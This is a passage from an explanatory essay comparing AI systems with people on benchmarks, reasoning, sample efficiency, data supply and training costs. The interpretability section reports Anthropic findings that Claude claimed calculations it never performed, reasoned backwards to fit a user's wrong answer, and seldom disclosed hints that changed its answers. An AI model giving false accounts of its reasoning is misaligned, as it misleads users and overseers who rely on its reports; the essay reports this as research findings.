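On the first two tests, both models beat the average person at a small fraction of the cost. The panel gets credit for any puzzle that at least two members solved. Its perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 was guaranteed, because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

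Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in that setup, and the run cost $24,200, about six times as much as the run with the adapter. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person playing a game can remember their reasoning between moves.

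With the adapter, September's GPT-6 Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score in closed environments does not prove AGI.

A solver can also do well on ARC without any general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer trained only on ARC data, like the tiny recursive networks of 2025. Training it and generating its answers took about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles, more than the average person, but it can't write a sentence. High scores are therefore stronger evidence of general ability in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can also do many other tasks.

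### The Illusion of Thinking

Tests of this kind check answers. In June 2025 researchers at Apple tried to examine the reasoning itself, and their paper became the best-known argument that reasoning models only appear to think. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles that they could make steadily larger:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
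- Checker Jumping: make two rows of coloured pieces change places along a line.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models were clearly better on medium ones. Past a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

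Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began partly as a joke and listed Claude as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Solutions for the largest towers would also have exceeded the output limit. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens a move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, and the models could write about 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote correct ones.

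The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the cases it covers. The output limit explains less, because ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was failing at that size. Small slips are a more likely cause, because a solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the ten-disk puzzle only about once in 29,000 attempts. Accuracy can therefore collapse without any sudden loss of understanding. The paper gave no scores for people, and few people could dictate 1,023 moves from memory without a mistake.

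Later work supports this reading. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, but they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases. That November, Meyerson and colleagues divided a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves, asked a small language model for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The system made no mistakes. This showed that a model can reliably carry out a very long procedure, but it didn't test whether a model can discover one, because the researchers had supplied the strategy.

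Newer models still lose track when they work unaided, as StateBench found with GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on long lists of swaps. The Riemann proof, which used a checker to catch errors, is a far longer chain of reasoning than any of Apple's puzzles. Apple's result is good evidence that models, like people, are unreliable at long calculations without tools, but poor evidence that the models' reasoning is an illusion.

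### From Dallas to Austin

A model's written chain of thought is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer, so Anthropic's researchers looked inside the network. For their 2025 tracing work, they built a substitute for a small Claude model, replacing its neurons with a larger set of "features" that are easier to interpret. They mapped which features influence which others, then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to check the map.

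As a check, researchers replaced Texas with California in the model's middle step, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A model that had only memorised "Dallas, so Austin" would still have answered Austin, so this one was using the middle step.

Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, one putting the total near 92 and the other finding a last digit of 5. This is harder to compare with human thinking. People may also have two systems for arithmetic. In 1999 Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual volunteers new sums in one language. The volunteers were slower to give exact answers in their other language, but no slower at estimating. But a person who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 follows deliberate steps and can usually report them correctly, whereas Claude described that method without having used it.

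People are often wrong about their own thinking in other ways. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position as a reason. So when a thinker gives a false account of its own method, that is not a sign that it is unlike us.

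Anthropic also found that when Claude couldn't easily work out the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have calculated it, though the researchers found no sign of a calculation. If a user suggested a wrong answer, Claude could work backwards from that answer to find steps that led to it. In a separate study, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

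These methods explain only part of what happens in a network. Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though no prompt was longer than a few dozen words. The methods are far from being able to trace a network's reasoning through six weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why ability is uneven

The unevenness arises partly because developers can train a model most intensively on tasks where a program can score the attempts. Their training choices affect benchmark results. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but puts it behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Mowshowitz describes its successor as highly intelligent but very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out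 what the user wanted. That judgment rests on users' impressions, but it fits the failures at Epoch.

Published benchmark scores tend to come from the kinds of task that models do best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI manages in real work are much shorter than popular forecasts suggest.

Long tasks also reveal weaknesses in current systems. In the card game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the highest, where top human players win about 85%, according to Mantell and Stewart. On ShellBench, a test of everyday chores involving email, calendars and receipts, GPT-6 Astra had the best score of any model but succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. In one chore, the agents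 failed to notice that a child had to be collected from school 79.5% of the time.

Other gaps come from skills that people rarely describe in text, such as how to grip a wet plate. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that when nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot, the best could play a toy piano, but none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. By 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Our ability to grasp objects has had far longer to evolve than our ability to do algebra. People's abilities are uneven too, but we tend not to notice because we judge difficulty by what we find hard.

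### Human-like in which sense

The evidence is strongest that current systems can match people's results. They equal or surpass nearly everyone in mathematics and on abstract puzzles, but fall short on work that needs judgment about what matters. These findings are about particular tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

Current systems come close to matching the breadth of people's abilities but don't yet do so. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work that people do on a computer. The model planned a business from a single prompt, screening 22 ideas and reading the public agendas of 201 local governments, but many tasks still contain parts where it falls well behind people. Mollick's standard also excludes physical work, dealing with other people and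 most actual jobs, so meeting it would take less than matching the whole range of human abilities.

Current systems resemble people least in how they learn. They need far more examples than people do, and Epoch AI's July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience on a complex board game.

Only some of the intermediate steps inside a model are ones a person would take. Researchers have traced too few to say whether such steps make up the majority in difficult reasoning.

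Unevenness counts against deep learning only if the gaps last. A weakness that survived every new generation of models would suggest that the method lacks something, and the inability to learn after release may be such a weakness. Many other weaknesses are shrinking quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. Six months before the 98% result in Slay the Spire, the best models struggled to beat the game. The unevenness shows that current systems don't match people at everything, but it is weak evidence that deep networks can't.

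The failure to notice that the token limit, not the models, had caused the missing answers in Epoch's experiment is much better evidence against the word "human-like". ASCII.jp reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A person who could do that would almost certainly have noticed the cause.

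## How much experience networks need compared with people

People are far more sample-efficient than language models, meaning they need far less data to reach a given level of skill. An essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18, or roughly 260 million tokens. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 125,000 times as many.

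The human figure may be too high. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech addressed to other people. That would be 36 to 126 million words by age 18, not counting what they read. A lower figure would widen the gap between people and networks, so the serious objections concern what the comparison leaves out.

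### Evolution, the senses and breadth

Evolution might count as prior training, since a newborn's brain is far from a network with random parameters. But the genome is too small to hold trained parameters. Its three billion letters carry at most 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would take up about 2,000 times as much space. Patel's site suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good goals for the brain to optimise, and that each person learns the equivalent of a network's parameters within a lifetime.

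A small genome can still provide a large head start, because a few simple rules, like the one Bengio and LeCun described for wiring the optic nerve, could greatly reduce the experience a child needs. A better reply to the evolutionary objection is that educated people still learn new skills quickly. A programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another language, but developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. Models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, but developers evidently don't find this reliable enough.

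The gap narrows a lot if the comparison includes what people see and feel. Epoch AI's researchers treat a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, 18 years of waking sight come to 11 billion tokens, and V4 Pro's training data is about 3,000 times larger. Measured in raw signals, a person could receive more data than V4 Pro. If each of the roughly one million fibres in an optic nerve carried one byte a second, two eyes would deliver about 760 terabytes by age 18, compared with about 130 terabytes of training text for V4 Pro.

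People don't need all this sensory data in order to think. Blind children learn language largely without difficulty, as Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, although sight seems to speed up the learning. Deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and reason as well as anyone else. So neither sight nor hearing can be the main explanation. But blind and deaf people still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they act, so the evidence doesn't rule out LeCun's and Sutton's view that such experience matters.

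Models also learn much more than any one person does, including dozens of languages, law, medicine and the plots of minor novels. If that breadth were worth the separate educations of 1,000 people, the gap in text would fall from 125,000 to 125. Nobody knows the right number, so narrow skills make a cleaner test. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all 16 years of earlier physical experience count as training, Patel's site estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. (They also need their cars to drive much better than a teenager.)

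### Whether a larger network would need less text

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and the largest language models may have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks learn more from each token, so perhaps the gap would close if networks grew to the size of a brain. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their models suggests otherwise:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

When a developer divides a compute budget between parameters N and tokens D in the best way, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. The reducible loss is therefore

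(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

A network of unlimited size has no parameter term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, as long as B/D′^β equals that whole sum. Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Chinchilla's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, an infinitely large network would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. With Epoch AI's 2024 refit, the factor is about 7. Either saving would close only a small part of a 125,000-fold gap.

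The calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance between parameters and training text. Most models now train on much more text per parameter than that, so enlarging them would reduce the text they need by more. For V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives a reduction of about 23 times, to 1.4 trillion tokens, though it was not designed for networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. Those 1.4 trillion tokens would still be more than 5,000 times what a person takes in.

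The formula also assumes that the network reads each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of at least 5 billion tokens, but if it holds for a person's 260 million, a network of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.50, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. That network would typically give the right token a probability of 3%, compared with Chinchilla's 14%.

Most importantly, the constants describe transformers trained in the usual way. A different architecture or training method could have a different B or β, and small changes in either would greatly change the amount of text needed. Halving B would reduce it by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, which is a larger reduction than unlimited parameters would give. Cutting B to a twenty-seventh would close the whole gap. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against relying on size alone, but it provides little evidence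 about deep learning in general.

Gwern (2024) proposes one candidate for such a method in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. It would train enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very large corrections at each step. The networks would perform badly for most of the run and then settle into a solution that generalises as people do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right, but it would be feasible to test.

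### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tests what networks can learn from about as much language as a child hears. Its main track allows 100 million words, a little more than most children hear by 13, and a smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers supply a collection made up mostly of transcribed speech, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

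The first round, in 2023, drew 162 models. Warstadt and colleagues compared the winner, ELC-BERT, with Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens:

| Test | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Dialogue, questions and word meanings | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Generalising by grammar, not by surface features | 0.47 | 0.26 |
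| Weighted total | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Without the last of the four tests, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead of ELC-BERT instead of behind it. The understanding test also favored ELC-BERT, because ELC-BERT received extra training for each task while Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt. The grammar result is more impressive, because the best small models came within about three points of people. A network can therefore learn most of English grammar from the number of words a child hears.

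A 12-year-old can follow new instructions and explain a joke, but a network trained on about as many words as the child has heard doesn't learn to think from them. When the BabyLM organisers tried the understanding tasks on their baseline models without extra training, the models did no better than chance. Three years later, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) still describes learning from examples in a prompt as hard to instil at this size.

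Attempts to make training more like childhood have mostly failed to improve results. Many teams in the first round put simple sentences before complex ones, with little success. In the second round, no model trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Gul and colleagues report that models that learned by interacting with another model didn't beat those that only read. Children clearly benefit from conversation, so these failures probably reflect current methods more than how children learn. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used a more technical method: it learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

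Mueller and colleagues found that more training compute was strongly associated with higher scores in the second round, even with the amount of text fixed. The organisers have since limited entries to about ten passes through the data, partly because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

### Spending computation to save text

Other researchers study how far computing can replace text, without trying to imitate children. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a setting in which the amount of text is fixed, but developers can use as much computing as they like for larger models, more passes through the text or stronger safeguards against memorising it.

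Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained networks on only 200 million tokens, fewer than a person takes in by adulthood. With the usual training method, too many passes or too many parameters made predictions on new text worse, because the networks were memorising. Weight decay counteracts this by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that only weights that keep improving predictions stay large. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With this setting, larger models kept improving, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the usual method.

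Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped further. Each network starts from different random parameters and learns somewhat different patterns, so some of their errors cancel out. With unlimited networks of unlimited size, the projected loss was 3.17, which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Kim and colleagues actually trained five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the usual method would need 3.75 times as much text to match their combined result.

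In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, training networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the corrections during a run and saved a copy of the network at each low point. Each new copy learned from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. A final step set how much weight each copy's predictions received. After 960 passes in total, the combined system predicted as well as a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much text. The multiple was already about 12 after 256 passes, so nearly four times the computing improved the result only slightly.

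These are large savings for two years' work, but nowhere near 125,000. It is also unclear whether they would hold at full scale, since nobody has published a test on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and project a roughly constant saving beyond that. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, 2026) studied repeating and paraphrasing text and found that computing becomes a poorer substitute for data as models and datasets grow. The two studies used different methods, so both could be right.

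### How much computing a brain uses

People may need less text partly because they do more computing for each word. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but 10^15 FLOP per second is a common assumption. Over 30 years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, that comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP, a little more than Chinchilla's training run. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run it lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the brain estimate. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

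These ratios are very uncertain. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for matching what a brain does. Across that range, GPT-6 Astra's training took 10 to 100,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years.

On the middle assumption, the gap in computing is much smaller than the gap in text. V4 Pro's pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule, ten times the brain's 30-year total. It used about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A brain would use about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for each token a person takes in by 18, some 7,500 times as much. Most of the brain's computing goes to seeing, moving and running the body rather than to language, but the comparison does suggest that the work of Kim, Mandal and their colleagues brings networks closer to the brain by using more computing per word.

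### How long the text will last

Inefficient learning would matter less if text were unlimited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the supply by counting web pages. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at about 4 bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, the researchers estimate a total of about 510 trillion tokens. They then keep only the 10% to 40% that is good enough to train on, and multiply by 3 to 5 because models can train on the same text more than once.

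The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there was an 80% chance developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The stock would last until about 2028 if developers divided compute between model size and training text as Chinchilla did, but would run out in 2027 if they used five times as much text per parameter.

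The first version of the forecast, in 2022, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then learned that well-filtered web pages can be better for training than books and papers, which made the estimate of usable text five times as large. They also found that repeating text during training does little harm at first, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the current estimate. Leading American laboratories don't publish their figures and may have used much more.

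Repeating text can't stretch the supply for long. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research in which up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that. Developers could also keep the text fixed and make their models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute before progress levelled off. This limit is equivalent to the saving of 8.5 times, since both come from the same formula.

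Private messages would add more text, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that companies will use them on a large scale, for legal reasons and because rival platforms hold them. Laboratories are instead paying people to write new material. *A Stargate for Data* credits such targeted collection with much of the past year's visible progress, including OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. That may overstate its effect, but targeted collection would explain why models are still improving quickly in some subjects while general text becomes scarcer.

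### Training on a model's own writing

Models can also write training text, which at first looked dangerous. In 2024, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and elsewhere reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model is trained on the previous one's output, the text turns to gibberish within a few generations. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a report in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, compares this to making photocopies of photocopies.

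Models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare events first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual bird, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. The successor then learns nothing about it. Each generation loses more of the unusual cases, and later generations don't recover them.

Networks trained on text written by other networks can get worse, which is called model collapse, but this depends on throwing the original text away. Kim and colleagues trained a new network, the student, on a mixture of the real text and text written by a teacher network of the same size. The student predicted new text clearly better than its teacher. When the teacher was a group of eight networks, a single student kept 83% of the group's advantage. The synthetic text added no new facts about the world, but it helped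 the student learn more from the facts in the real text.

A checker can add something new. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes many attempts and learns from those that pass, so the training material can be better than its usual output. This works well where answers are easy to check, but it does not supply the missing bird or a fact that nobody has written down.

### When the waste matters

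Poor sample efficiency is probably not a serious obstacle for common office work, because one trained model can work on millions of projects at once. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, since they could then work on only one project at a time. But if a model is trained on 125,000 times as much text as a person reads and is used by more than 125,000 people, it has needed less text per user than one person reads.

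Robotics is different because the internet has no comparable supply of robot movements to learn from. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. According to Patel's site, companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but that is still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. Ordinary video can replace some of the demonstrations, as it did for V-JEPA 2, though that system learned only simple movements.

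Rare tasks are hard to automate because few customers share the cost of collecting demonstrations. A developer can pay hundreds of specialists to demonstrate contract drafting because many law firms need it, but is unlikely to do the same for a procedure that one factory uses or a disease with 30 recorded cases. How much this limits automation depends on how much of each job such tasks make up, which varies widely. Even programmers, much of whose work AI now does, regularly meet problems unlike anything in the training data.

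Learning on the job combines both difficulties, since every workplace is different and provides few examples. The simplest remedy is to keep notes or transcripts and put them in the prompt. V4 Pro accepts a million tokens, or about 800,000 words, which is as much as an employee would hear and read in ten 40-hour weeks at 2,000 words an hour. But the model has to process this material every time it starts afresh, and on StateBench leading models failed to track changing values in far shorter inputs. Reading about a skill, such as riding a bicycle, is also a poor substitute for practising it.

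The alternative is to keep adjusting the parameters after release, but networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones this way. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network one set of addition facts and then a second set, and it quickly forgot the first. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the forgetting but takes more computing, and a model that learned separately for every customer would need a different set of parameters for each. Developers can instead collect experience from many copies and use it to train the next version. Every copy of that version then benefits from the experience of each earlier one, which people can't do, but an office that corrects its model may have to wait months for the improvement.

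## What training costs in money, chips, power and time

Training a new version on collected experience means paying for another run. The largest runs now use about two billion times as much computation as in 2012, when AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Its training took about 90 passes through the photographs and roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. One of the chips that trained Llama 3 could do that work in about 20 minutes.

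GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule, that took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and researchers at Google later estimated that the run took about 15 days on 10,000 chips. For later models, most of the compute figures in the table below come from Epoch AI, and the durations come from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, its 2024 forecast. The last column gives the cost of the same computing today, assuming that Nvidia's H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and sustain the speed they reached on Llama 3.

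| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Duration | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 (estimate) | 5 to 6 days | under $1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | about 15 days | $440,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | about 100 days (speculative) | $29 million |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 72 days | $53 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | unknown | $690 million |
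| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 (press report) | unknown | $1.4 billion |

Developers paid more than this for the older models because older chips did less computation per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028*, an independent forecast, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 chips of the generation before the H100. Over 100 days, that comes to 58 million chip-hours, or $115 million at the same hourly price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

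The 2026 figures are the least certain. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the hardware. About 300 megawatts of chips, working for three months at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is close to the press figure for GPT-6 Astra, but neither company has published its own figure. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even its "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 30.

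### Growth rates that cannot all continue

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives four growth rates. The right-hand column shows the total growth from each rate if it lasted five years.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language model runs | 5 times | 3,125 times |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5 times | 525 times |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | 98 times |
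| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 7 times |

Training compute has grown mainly because developers spend more. Each year, spending grows by a factor of 3.5 and compute per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Their product, 5.2, is roughly the yearly growth factor of training compute. With a constant budget, training compute would grow by a factor of only 1.49 a year.

Chip production sets another limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. At the speed H100s reached in training Llama 3, they could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. GPT-6 Astra's training took about half a percent of that. But the computing used in the largest runs is growing twice as fast as new chip capacity. If that continued, a single run's share would double every year,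 reaching a tenth of the world's AI computing in a little over four years and all of it in under eight.

The cost trend is the least certain of the four. In September 2025, Epoch AI still estimated that training cost was growing 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the record cost of a training run, which has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, or roughly twofold a year. The slower growth may reflect secrecy about costs more than restraint in spending, because the chart includes only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate.

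### The final run is a small part of the bill

Developers run a long series of experiments before the final training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with the cost of the experiments for OpenAI and two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public.

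| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to synthetic data, tests of new methods, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. The final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

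If OpenAI's ratio still held in 2026, a $1.4 billion run would imply about $14 billion of research computing. A developer could make its final run several times larger by cutting back on experiments, but that would be riskier. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, says developers want to be sure they have the right method before committing so much money.

A company that copies a leader's methods should need fewer experiments, but three companies are too few to show how large the effect is. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and much of MiniMax's depends on a rough estimate for one video model.

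### Why a run cannot simply last longer

A developer short of chips could let a training run continue for years, but a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of T years has to start T years before that date, with the chips and methods of the time. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computation is proportional to

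T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods make each operation three times as productive and hardware performance for the same price grows 1.35 times. Together these give a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is gradual. By the same formula, a 12-month run still achieves 94% of the best result, while a two-year run achieves less than half. The limit also depends on what a developer can change during the run. Epoch AI's original 2022 analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, put it at under three months for a developer who could not upgrade the hardware mid-run and 1.2 years for one who could.

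Training runs have a time limit only because the field is moving so fast. If methods stopped improving but chips kept improving at the same rate, the best length for a run would rise to more than three years. The longer training would partly make up for the lost progress in methods.

The length of the largest runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, but possibly as late as September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless developers add chips faster. Some runs are still much shorter than the limit, such as Microsoft's 38-day run in 2026.

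### Why it cannot simply use more chips

Spreading a training run over more chips speeds it up well only to a point, because some of the work has to happen in order. Each update to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one, and within each update the forward and backward passes go through the layers in order. Extra chips can only share the work within a single update.

One way to share it is to process more text at once. The batch size is the number of tokens that the network reads before each correction. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best correction. Once the estimate is good enough, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this approximation:

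improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + S/B)

B is the batch size, and S depends on how noisy the estimates are. When B equals S, a step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, which is 1.8 times the progress for ten times the computing. S rises as the model improves, because its remaining errors become harder to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assume that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 64 times the compute can use a batch only twice as large.

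Another way is to divide each layer among several chips. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. If its piece of the layer is too small, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. The chips also have to exchange results over connections that are even slower than main memory.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs with H100s and found that the chips begin to lose much of their efficiency above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 20 times GPT-6 Astra's reported compute. The loss is gradual at first, so a developer could exceed that level by buying more chips and wasting part of their capacity.

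Delay eventually stops a run from growing at all. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, including the exchange of results between chips, takes about 9 microseconds. A network with 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in each direction, needs 400 of them in sequence for every correction, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months then allow at most 2.2 billion corrections. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the network reads 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, which by Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters:

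6 × (4.4 × 10^14) × (8.8 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in that time. The assumptions matter a great deal, though, because the ceiling rises with the square of the batch size. If useful batch sizes grow with the cube root of compute, as researchers at DeepSeek found in 2024, efficiency does not start to fall until about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

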